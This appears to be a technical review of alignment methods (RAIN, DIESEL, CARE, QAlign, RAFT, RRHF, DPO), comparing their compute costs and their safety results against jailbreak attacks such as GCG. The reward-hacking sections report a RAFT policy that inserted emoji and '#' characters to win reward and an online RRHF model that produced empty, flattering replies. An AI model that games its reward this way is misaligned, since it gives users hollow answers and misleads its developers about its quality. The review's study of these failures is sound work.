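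Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, timed RAIN again on smaller chat models and found a much greater slowdown. RAIN took 20.03 times as long as ordinary generation on Llama 3 8B, 8.88 times as long on Mistral 7B and 22.59 times as long on Vicuna 7B. A reply that ordinarily takes 10 seconds would take RAIN about 40 seconds by the earlier measurements and between 89 and 226 seconds by these.

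Ganon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from the type of model. Chat models write longer and more detailed replies than the pretrained models in the original test, which would increase RAIN's running time. But ordinary generation also takes longer when the reply is longer, so the ratio would increase only if RAIN's running time rose faster than length. This is plausible, since the model rereads the conversation each time it judges a continuation, and the conversation gets longer as the reply does. However, Mistral is also a chat model, and its ratio was less than half that of the other two.

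Model size may also matter. Small models evaluate their own text poorly, and near-random scores average close to zero, so the search would rarely reach its threshold and would often run to the maximum number of passes. The two papers report times for different models, so their figures cannot separate the effects of size, reply length and search settings.

Ganon and colleagues also had a rival method to promote, and one of their main claims is that it is fast. However, their version of RAIN gave similar safety results to the original in the one case both papers cover, Vicuna 7B under GCG. GCG is an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a prompt to provoke a harmful reply. RAIN reduced its success rate from 90% to 76% in Ganon and colleagues' test and from 86% to 72% in Li and colleagues' test. The higher ratios are the best available guide to RAIN's delay for small chat models,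 and neither paper timed a large one.

### When the saving on training runs out

The delay determines how long RAIN stays cheaper than training. If training would have taken H GPU-hours, an ordinary reply takes t GPU-seconds and RAIN multiplies that time by k, the saving is gone after

3,600 · H / ( (k − 1) · t ) replies.

Suppose training takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million GPU-seconds, and a reply normally takes one GPU-second. A fourfold overhead adds three GPU-seconds per reply, so after 1.2 million replies the added compute equals the compute saved by skipping training. A twentyfold overhead adds 19 GPU-seconds per reply and reaches that point after about 189,000 replies. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day would reach those totals in 12 days and about 2 days, respectively.

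If RAIN replaces a smaller training run, the saving runs out proportionally sooner. RAIN also saves the human labor of collecting preference data, which the calculation leaves out.

It also assumes that RAIN runs on every reply. At a fourfold overhead, the saving in the first example would last for 24 million replies if a service used RAIN for only one prompt in twenty. Most prompts to a general chatbot are harmless, so there is a good case for running the search only when something seems wrong.

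### DIESEL: reranking tokens

Ganon and colleagues propose DIESEL, which changes the choice of each token as the model generates it, without a search tree or backtracking.

At every step, the program takes the model's five most probable next tokens. It adds each one to the reply so far and uses a small embedding model to compare the resulting text with a written list of unwanted concepts, such as "violence and violent crimes". A candidate's safety score γ is 1 minus its highest similarity to any concept on the list. The program then chooses the token with the highest value of

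P + α · d · γ,

where P is the token's original probability, d is the difference between the highest and lowest safety scores among the candidates, and α is 15. If even the safest candidate has a γ below 0.6, the program stops and returns a standard refusal.

The factor d keeps the method from interfering when the candidates are about equally safe. Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If their safety scores are 0.7 and 0.8, d is 0.1, their totals are 1.65 and 1.50, and the method picks the more probable token. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, d is 0.2, the totals are 2.4 and 2.7, and the method picks the safer token.

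The embedding model has about 24 million parameters, so it adds little memory or time. This overhead is also fixed, so the relative delay should shrink with larger language models. The table compares DIESEL with RAIN on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The success rates are averages over four kinds of attack, measured with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | With RAIN | With DIESEL | Time with RAIN | Time with DIESEL |
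|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 31% | 12% | 20.03× | 1.27× |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 59% | 18% | 8.88× | 2.01× |
| Vicuna 7B | 76% | 58% | 28% | 22.59× | 2.02× |

DIESEL was both faster and safer in this comparison, but RAIN works poorly on models of the size tested. In Li and colleagues' GCG test, RAIN cut the attack's success rate by only 14 percentage points on Vicuna 7B, but by 45 points on Vicuna 13B and 75 points on Vicuna 33B. The two methods differed most under an adaptive attack, against which RAIN had almost no effect on Llama 3 (92%, compared with 93% without a defense).

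DIESEL had little effect on ordinary question answering, lowering accuracy on three benchmarks by at most two percentage points. Every accuracy figure in that comparison is an even number, which suggests samples of about 50 questions, so a two-point drop may be a single question. Factual benchmarks are also a poor test of how DIESEL handles harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where a filter based on similarity seems most likely to interfere.

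DIESEL gives up the ability to revise tokens it has already chosen. Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that a token can look safe when DIESEL chooses it and later become part of a harmful sentence. The method also has trouble with vague categories such as misinformation, because a false statement need not resemble any phrase on the list.

### CARE: rewinding only when a guard objects

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps RAIN's ability to rewind but uses it only when a separate guard model detects a safety problem. The user sees the reply with a short delay because the newest 40 tokens stay in a hidden buffer. The guard model checks the whole reply after every 20 new tokens. If it judges the text unsafe, the program deletes the buffer, returns the language model to its earlier state and has it write that part again, with up to five attempts.

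For the new attempt, the model reads its deleted text and writes a brief self-criticism beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the buffer and becomes part of the reply, so the text that follows tends to be consistent with it. RAIN instead discards a bad continuation and searches for a better one, without giving the model an explanation of what was wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested the system with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. In a preliminary test without intervention, a classifier judged 12.28% of the model's replies harmful. The table compares ways of rewriting text after a rollback. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o. Wait tokens are the average number of tokens the user has to wait for because of the buffer and the rewriting.

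| What happens after a rollback | Harmful replies | Quality | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply tries again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| The program supplies the opening apology only | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| A reward signal guides each token (ARGS) | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| The program subtracts an unsafe model's token scores (contrastive decoding) | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| The model writes a self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

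Rewinding achieves little by itself because the model often repeats the mistake when it tries again from the same point with no new information. Starting the new text with an apology produces most of the improvement, and the full self-criticism adds a smaller gain.

The table also supports intervening selectively. When Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding at the same strength to every token of every reply, 6.55% of replies were still harmful and the quality score fell to 0.01. Applying it only to flagged passages made replies safer and kept most of the quality.

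A larger buffer helped more than more attempts did. With more attempts, the share of harmful replies leveled off at about 4.5%, while a larger buffer reduced it to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. This makes sense because the program can only delete text the user has not seen, so a larger buffer lets it return to a point before the reply went wrong. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

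CARE's delay is not directly comparable with RAIN's. A wait of 57 tokens consists of 40 for the initial buffer and 17 for rewriting, which is an average of about 0.4 rewrites per reply. The measure does not include the time the guard model takes for its checks. The guard also needs memory for its weights, which would be 26 GB if it had 13 billion parameters, like the classifier that judged the final replies. Training the guard requires outside safety data, which RAIN does without.

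### Sampling instead of searching

RAIN and best-of-N both look for the response with the best score. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, argue that this is the wrong goal when the scorer is imperfect. Their method, QAlign, draws responses from the distribution

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where p is the frozen model's probability, r is the reward and β sets how much weight the original model keeps. This distribution is the exact solution to the RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty. PPO trains a policy to approximate it for all prompts at once, while QAlign approximates it separately for each prompt.

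The method starts with one ordinary response and repeats three steps.

1. Choose a random position in the current response.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the model write a new ending.
3. Score the new response y′ and accept it in place of the current response y with probability min( 1, exp( (r(x, y′) − r(x, y)) / β ) · |y| / |y′| ), where |y| is the length of y. Otherwise, keep y.

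With β at 0.5 and responses of equal length, the program always accepts a response with a higher score than the current one, and 37% of the time it accepts one that scores half a point lower. It therefore doesn't search only for the highest score. After many steps, it chooses the most common final answer among its samples or, for open-ended tasks, the response that overlaps most with the others.

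Faria and Smith applied QAlign to Tülu 3 8B after SFT and took 1,024 samples per question on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. QAlign's average accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 53.5% for best-of-N and 62.3% for a plain majority vote. The DPO-trained version of the model reached 65.6% when it also voted over 1,024 samples. Most of QAlign's lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA, where it scored 51.5% to DPO's 45.4%. DPO was slightly ahead on three of the other four benchmarks. None of the benchmarks measures harmlessness, so these results don't establish whether QAlign would match RAIN on it.

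QAlign generates about half as many tokens as best-of-N for the same number of samples, because each new response reuses part of the last one. But it has to generate its responses one after another, while best-of-N can generate them all at the same time. With 500-token responses, QAlign generates about 256,000 tokens for 1,024 samples, which would take about 43 minutes per prompt at 100 tokens a second.

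The comparison with DPO also depends on how many prompts the model answers. Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training took 1.75 × 10^19 operations. An 8-billion-parameter model uses roughly 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token, so QAlign would reach that total after about 4,300 prompts of this length, not counting the reward model's operations. QAlign is better suited to a few difficult questions, or to a model whose weights a developer cannot change, than to a busy chatbot.

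### Training a small controller, and newer methods

Another option is to freeze the language model and train a much smaller network to control it. *Token-Level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, MARA. A network with about 4 million parameters goes through the language model's candidate tokens in order of probability and accepts or rejects each one. If it rejects all the others, it has to accept the last.

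MARA brings back reinforcement learning, a reward model and a value model, but updates only small networks. Training the controller needs 0.064 GB for its weights and optimizer data, using the earlier count of 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The frozen language model and the models that supply the reward still have to fit in memory.

Averaged over seven language models on one safety dataset, MARA's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 20.8 percentage points against RLHF and 9.4 against DPO. Gains in safety could reduce helpfulness. With Zhang and colleagues' preferred setting for Mistral 7B v0.3, MARA's margin of wins over losses was +50.8 points on harmlessness but −17.4 on helpfulness. MARA generated 31 tokens a second, compared with 21 for Aligner, which uses a second language model to rewrite finished replies. That comparison does not measure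 how much MARA slows the original model.

The delay remains a problem for newer methods. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a way to transfer alignment between models by combining their token scores, and its default setting made three 8-billion-parameter models 4.9 to 6.5 times slower. A faster setting took about twice as long as ordinary generation and kept roughly 80% of the safety benefit. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports that its method's running time is comparable to best-of-N's on short replies and compares better on long ones. The method saves time by intervening mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token.

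### Over-optimization without training

Over-optimization can occur even when the weights are frozen. If a scorer sometimes gives high marks to bad responses, a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one, and the selection procedure will choose it.

Faria and Smith observed this with best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its errors fell at first as they drew more responses, and for a while it did better than QAlign. Then its errors began to rise, while QAlign's kept falling. When they switched from a reward model trained for mathematics to a general one, best-of-N's errors began to rise at a smaller amount of compute.

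They explain this by relating N to the strength of the KL penalty. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, best-of-N behaves roughly like RLHF with

β ≈ σ / ( √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) ).

With σ at 1, β is about 0.62 for N = 16 and 0.32 for N = 1,024. Drawing more responses therefore weakens the constraint that keeps the result close to the original model. QAlign keeps β fixed, so more compute only brings the samples closer to the same target.

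*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. It studies a softer version in which a high-scoring response is more likely to be chosen, but not guaranteed to be. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) examines whether a better selection rule could let quality keep rising with compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers one such rule, based on the idea that reward models make their worst mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of responses. Its cautious version of best-of-N kept improving as N grew, while the standard version improved and then declined.

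These studies concern separate reward models, so they do not measure the effect in RAIN, where the model evaluates its own text. The same reasoning applies, however, because a longer search has more chances to find harmful text that the model rates as harmless. RAIN's stopping rule and its preference for probable text offer some protection, but Li and colleagues' main experiments do not show how harmlessness changes as the search gets longer. CARE has a similar risk, because retrying until the guard accepts the output favors text that the guard wrongly accepts.

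### Fine-tuning on RAIN's replies

Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the delay by fine-tuning the model on replies generated with RAIN. The developer would run the search only once, to produce those replies, and the fine-tuned model would then respond at ordinary speed. They left this for future work, and no published test of it was found.

This would take a modest amount of compute. If an ordinary reply takes one GPU-second, as in the earlier illustration, generating 50,000 replies with RAIN would take about 56 GPU-hours at a fourfold overhead or 278 at a twentyfold one, plus the fine-tuning itself. RAIN would then be a source of training data, and the question of how quickly training converges makes sense only in this case. The model could also learn from replies that RAIN had misjudged, and no search would run afterwards to catch new mistakes.

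*InfAlign* (2024) examines the related question of how to train a model when the developer knows what procedure will generate its replies. One procedure it tests draws complete responses until one passes a reward threshold, up to a maximum of 32. The threshold was the 85th percentile of the original model's rewards, so that model would need between six and seven draws on average. *InfAlign* shows that the best training objective depends on the procedure, but its method still requires repeated sampling when the model is used. Li and colleagues' proposal would remove the search at that stage, just as RAFT removes the need for best-of-N sampling by fine-tuning a model on the responses that a reward model ranks highest.

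## How RAFT and RRHF fine-tune on ranked responses

RAFT and RRHF replace the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on responses that a reward model has ranked. Two groups published them independently in April 2023. Both methods move best-of-N sampling from inference to training, so the fine-tuned model responds at normal speed.

### RAFT: fine-tuning on the best of K

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe reward-ranked fine-tuning as a cycle of three steps.

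1. The current model writes K responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
3. The model trains on the responses that remain, with the ordinary SFT loss.

The updated model then writes responses to the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the reward stops rising. In the main experiments, each batch had 2,048 prompts and K was 8, 16 or 32. With K at 32, the model writes 65,536 responses per cycle and trains on 2,048 of them.

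Dong and colleagues repeat the cycle because raising K soon brings little benefit. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the expected reward of the best of K responses exceeds that of a single response by at most √( (B²/2) · ln K ). Going from 8 responses to 32 quadruples the sampling but raises this limit by only 29%. Each new cycle starts from a better model, so the best responses also improve.

RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward or adding a constant changes nothing. It can also subtract a KL penalty from each score before ranking.

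### RRHF: a loss for the whole ranking

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also trains the model on the best response, but adds a second loss that uses the others. The responses can come from the model itself, other models or people. Most experiments used six responses per prompt: four from the starting model, plus the chosen and rejected responses from the HH dataset. The reward model scores them once, before training starts.

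During training, the program computes the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each response:

p_i = (1 / |y_i|) · Σ_t log π( y_i,t | x, y_i,<t ),

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. Without the division, long responses would score low simply because they have more tokens. The ranking loss covers every pair in which response j has a higher reward than response i:

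L_rank = Σ_(r_i < r_j) max( 0, p_i − p_j ).

A pair adds nothing to L_rank if the model already gives the better response a higher p. The other term is the SFT loss on the response with the highest reward, L_ft = −Σ_t log π( y_best,t | x, y_best,<t ). Training minimizes L_rank + L_ft.

Suppose a prompt has three responses.

| Response | Reward | p |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.2 |
| B | 1 | −0.9 |
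| C | 0 | −1.0 |

A has the highest reward but the lowest p. The pair of A and B adds −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3 to the loss, and the pair of A and C adds −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2. The pair of B and C is already in the right order and adds nothing, so L_rank is 0.5. If A is 10 tokens long, L_ft is 12 and the total is 12.5. The update makes A more probable through both terms and B and C less probable through the ranking loss. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would give the same result.

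The ranking loss is small in this example, but it produced most of the improvement in one of Yuan and colleagues' tests. Alpaca 7B started with an average reward of −1.18. Training with L_ft alone, which is close to a single cycle of RAFT, raised it to −1.14, while training with both losses raised it to −1.03. Giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as much weight made the results worse.

### What the methods remove

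Neither RAFT nor RRHF uses a policy gradient, which raises or lowers each token's probability by an amount that depends on its advantage, so neither needs a value model to estimate advantages. RRHF also drops the reference model, and RAFT needs one only for the optional KL penalty. Both still use a reward model, and RAFT still requires repeated sampling, which is usually the slowest part of PPO.

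Sampling, scoring and training are separate stages, so a developer can load one model at a time. The results below use the earlier count for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Stage | Model in memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Policy, frozen | 14 GB |
| Scoring | Reward model, frozen | 14 GB |
| Fine-tuning | Policy, in training | 112 GB |
| PPO, for comparison | All four at once | 252 GB |

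The peak is 112 GB, the same as for SFT and 56% less than for PPO.

Dong and colleagues do not report memory use in gigabytes, but they could fully fine-tune LLaMA 7B with RAFT on eight 48 GB GPUs, while full PPO ran out of memory. They therefore ran PPO with LoRA. By the same count, PPO with LoRA needs little more than the 56 GB for four sets of 16-bit weights, which is half of what RAFT needs with full fine-tuning. RAFT with LoRA would need about 14 GB.

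RRHF can need more memory than PPO for activations, which the count leaves out. Its ranking loss compares all the responses to a prompt, so the GPU normally processes them together and stores activations for each one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes GPU use for a single prompt higher than PPO's. On their 80 GB cards, they processed at most one prompt per GPU at a time.

Separating the stages also lets one model learn from another's responses. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B on responses that LLaMA 7B generated during RAFT. It reached an average reward of 0.74, compared with 0.21 when trained on its own responses.

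### Whether RAFT converges faster than PPO

Dong and colleagues conclude that RAFT typically converges faster and more robustly than PPO. Their evidence for language models comes from LLaMA 7B on the HH dataset, after SFT. They considered a run converged when its reward stayed around the same level for three consecutive iterations. The last column gives the hours multiplied by eight, the number of GPUs.

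| Run | Iterations | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, K = 8 | 15–18 | 5 | 40 |
| RAFT, K = 16 | 10–12 | 6.05 | 48 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 10–12 | 7.05 | 56 |
| PPO with LoRA, fastest setting | not reported | 8.7 | 70 |

These times include sampling, which is the main reason they rise with K. The learning curves plot reward against iterations, so they don't show how much sampling each iteration takes. RAFT needs fewer iterations with K at 32 than with K at 8, but it generates roughly 655,000 to 786,000 responses instead of 246,000 to 295,000 and takes two hours longer.

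RAFT was 19% to 43% faster than PPO in wall-clock time. This lead is modest, and it comes from a comparison on one model and one dataset in which RAFT updated all the weights while PPO updated only LoRA matrices. The researchers tried three KL weights and two learning rates for PPO. The fastest PPO run used a KL weight of 0.01, but the PPO rewards they list come from runs at 0.05 and 0.1, so the speed and quality figures describe different settings.

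Those two PPO runs reached average rewards of 2.16 and 2.08, compared with 2.29 for RAFT with K at 32. In a human evaluation on 100 prompts, RAFT won 66 comparisons and lost 14 against PPO with the KL weight of 0.1, but won 44 and lost 32 against PPO with the weight of 0.05. RAFT's advantage therefore depended a good deal on the PPO settings.

The evidence for RAFT's robustness comes from a test that added random noise to the reward. PPO converged much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT stayed close to its noise-free run. Noise affects RAFT only when it changes which response ranks first, whereas in PPO it disturbs both the policy and the value model. But the researchers did not shift the rewards to start near zero in this test, although they did so elsewhere because it usually makes PPO more stable. The test also does not measure sensitivity to the learning rate,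 which they kept fixed for RAFT.

### RRHF against PPO on the HH dataset

Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with PPO from three starting models. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca 7B | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca 7B after SFT on HH | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

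When human judges compared the two Alpaca models without the extra SFT, RRHF won 27 comparisons against PPO, lost 25 and tied 48. The paper describes this as RRHF outperforming PPO, but a difference of two wins in 100 comparisons could easily be chance.

LLaMA earned a higher reward after training, but its text became less natural. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under another language model, rose from 21 to 67 with RRHF and to 43 with PPO. The reward is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the same reward model guided the training and it agrees with human preferences only 68% of the time. PPO used settings for a different model with 6 billion parameters, so tuning might have improved its results.

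RRHF's results depend heavily on the responses it trains on. When Yuan and colleagues used only the dataset's two responses to each prompt, all three models ended with the same reward, −1.31. Alpaca reached −1.02 when it also trained on its own samples, close to the −0.95 average for the best training response to each prompt. The researchers therefore describe RRHF as learning from best-of-n sampling. Drawing new responses from the trained model and training again raised the reward to −0.96, and a third round raised it to −0.94.

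Sampling and training each took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, for a total of 64 to 96 GPU-hours.

### Exploiting the reward model

RRHF usually samples responses before training, which limits how much the model can exploit errors in the reward model. Yuan and colleagues also tried an online version that sampled from the current model and updated the sampling policy every 32 steps. The reward quickly rose to 0.34, far above any other run, but the responses were friendly and had little substance, with many thanks and offers of further help. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to a more plausible −0.86, still better than PPO, but this version needed a reference model, and online training took about 30 hours.

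RAFT always samples from the current model, so it faces this risk in its standard form. In an early experiment, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began inserting them at random. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the selected responses became less diverse, and then cleaned or deleted the affected ones. A practical advantage of RAFT is that a developer can inspect the training data before each update.

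Dong and colleagues also tested for over-optimization by training with two weaker reward models and tracking how a better one scored the responses. With both RAFT and PPO, the better model's scores rose at first and then fell, even as the weaker model's scores kept rising or leveled off. With the smallest reward model, which had 124 million parameters, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO but then declined sharply. Replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning therefore does not prevent over-optimization, and they recommend stopping training early.

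### Training only on good responses

RAFT with K = 32 discards 31 of every 32 responses it generates. Each discarded response takes as much computation to generate as the one it keeps, but has no effect on the weights. PPO also learns from bad responses by making them less likely, as does GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a value model.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues, including Dong, tested how much this matters in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). They trained models on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, so RAFT kept the responses with correct answers. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT but still trains only on correct responses. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

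| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Iterative DPO, which trains on preference pairs and repeatedly collects new ones, reached 48.8% with the Qwen model. RAFT nearly matched PPO, and RAFT++ came within a percentage point of GRPO on both models.

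RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first. Both methods drew four responses per prompt, so comparing them by iteration is fairer here than in the original RAFT experiments. After about 100 iterations, RAFT++ slowed markedly, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++ leveled off slightly below GRPO.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions and has little new to learn from. When they raised the upper clipping limit to keep entropy higher, RAFT++ did better late in training.

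Training on correct responses makes their tokens more likely and every alternative less likely, including alternatives that would also lead to a correct answer. If a valid approach has a 10% chance of appearing in each response, it will be missing from about two-thirds of all sets of four responses, and training on the correct answers in those sets will tend to make it rarer. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves a related result for pass-or-fail rewards. Under its assumptions, policy-gradient training lowers entropy when it uses only correct responses and raises entropy when it uses only incorrect ones.

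In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training Qwen2.5-Math 7B only on correct responses improved pass@1, but with more than eight attempts the model solved fewer problems than before training. Training only on incorrect responses kept entropy high and often matched PPO and GRPO. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that using incorrect responses alone worked only for certain models, and concluded that training needs both correct and incorrect responses. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same fall in entropy on open-ended questions, so the effect extends beyond mathematics.

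The original RAFT experiments showed a milder effect that depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. After SFT, 25.0% of the two-word sequences in the model's responses were distinct. With K = 8, RAFT lowered this to 23.0% at a temperature of 0.7 but raised it to 26.3% at 1.0.

### Fresh samples and a single draw

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the general name for training a model on its own responses after discarding the bad ones. Many versions draw the responses only once, which takes less compute. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared this form with GRPO on a synthetic counting task, using Qwen3 4B and LoRA. On two sets of 100 prompts, one easy and one of mixed difficulty, each method used 19,200 responses. Rejection sampling drew them all from the starting model, while GRPO drew new ones from the current model at each of 300 steps.

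| Method | Accuracy, easy training prompts | Accuracy, mixed training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% |

A single draw produced little or no improvement in accuracy. One likely reason is that the method kept every correct response, so easy prompts dominated its training data. Hard prompts made up a third of the mixed prompts but supplied only 7% of the correct responses. RAFT's original rule of keeping one response per prompt would avoid this imbalance, although a hard prompt with no correct responses would still contribute nothing under a pass-or-fail reward.

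Chaudhry also tried three rounds with new samples on a subset of the mixed prompts. This cut GRPO's 10.9-point lead there by 3.2 points. Xiong and colleagues, who saw a much smaller gap, drew fresh responses at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems to choose from. Fresh samples and varied prompts could explain much of the difference between the two results, but Chaudhry did not test a version that resampled at every step.

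Rejection-sampling fine-tuning may do worse than reinforcement learning even when a stronger model supplies the responses. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), GRPO outperformed it in every language tested, even though the fine-tuning used responses from a model already trained with GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO is effectively a weighted form of supervised learning on both correct and incorrect responses. On that view, RAFT mainly loses the information in the incorrect ones.

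The compute saving in Chaudhry's test depended on the data and the tuning. On the mixed prompts, rejection-sampling fine-tuning used 7.0 GPU-hours, excluding the initial sampling, and GRPO used 27.1. On the easy prompts, rejection-sampling fine-tuning used more than GRPO, 21.3 GPU-hours against 15.5, because it trained for eight passes over nearly 14,000 correct responses. Searching for good settings on the mixed prompts took another 22.1 GPU-hours, for a total of 29.1, slightly more than GRPO used with a recipe from earlier work.

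## How DPO trains directly on preference pairs

RAFT and RRHF drop the value model but still need a reward model to rank responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither. It has the same objective as RLHF but trains the policy on preference pairs with a single loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in May, a month after the papers on RAFT and RRHF.

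### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where the sum covers all possible responses. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The exponential shifts probability towards responses with high rewards, and the normalizing term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. QAlign samples from this same distribution while generating text.

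Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

With this expression in place of r, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π*.

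The formula for π* is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by moving the policy towards π* in small steps, using sampled responses and their scores. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it with algebra. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is part of both rewards and cancels:

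P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

DPO replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, and makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimizes

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

This is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with β times a log-probability ratio in place of r, so training the policy is the same operation as training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues call the term that replaces r the implicit reward. They also derive a version of the loss for rankings of more than two responses.

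A small example shows why leaving out Z(x) does no harm. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If their rewards are 1 and 0 and β is 0.5, then Z(x) is 4.19 and the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Their implicit rewards are 0.28 and −0.72. Both are 0.72 lower than the true rewards, so they still differ by exactly 1.

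### What one pair does to the model

If the chosen response in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. With a β of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47.

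The gradient of the loss, which determines the update, is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The expression in square brackets makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. The table gives it for several cases with β at 0.1.

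| Case | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Right order | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Right order, wide margin | +10 | −20 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right order, both less probable | −10 | −15 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

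The last case has the same loss as the worked example, although the chosen response has become much less probable than before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, which causes one of the failures covered under "How DPO-style training can go wrong".

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without DPO's weight. On the summarization task, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A log-probability can fall without limit, so unweighted training can keep lowering the probability of a response that is already very unlikely. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, so training continues to widen the margin but with ever smaller updates. RRHF's ranking loss, by contrast, falls to zero once a pair is in the right order.

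The size of β determines how far the policy has to move to fit a preference. A margin of 1, which corresponds to a modelled preference of 73%, requires the log-ratios to differ by 10 if β is 0.1 and by 100 if β is 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, as a weaker KL penalty does in PPO.

### What DPO removes and what remains

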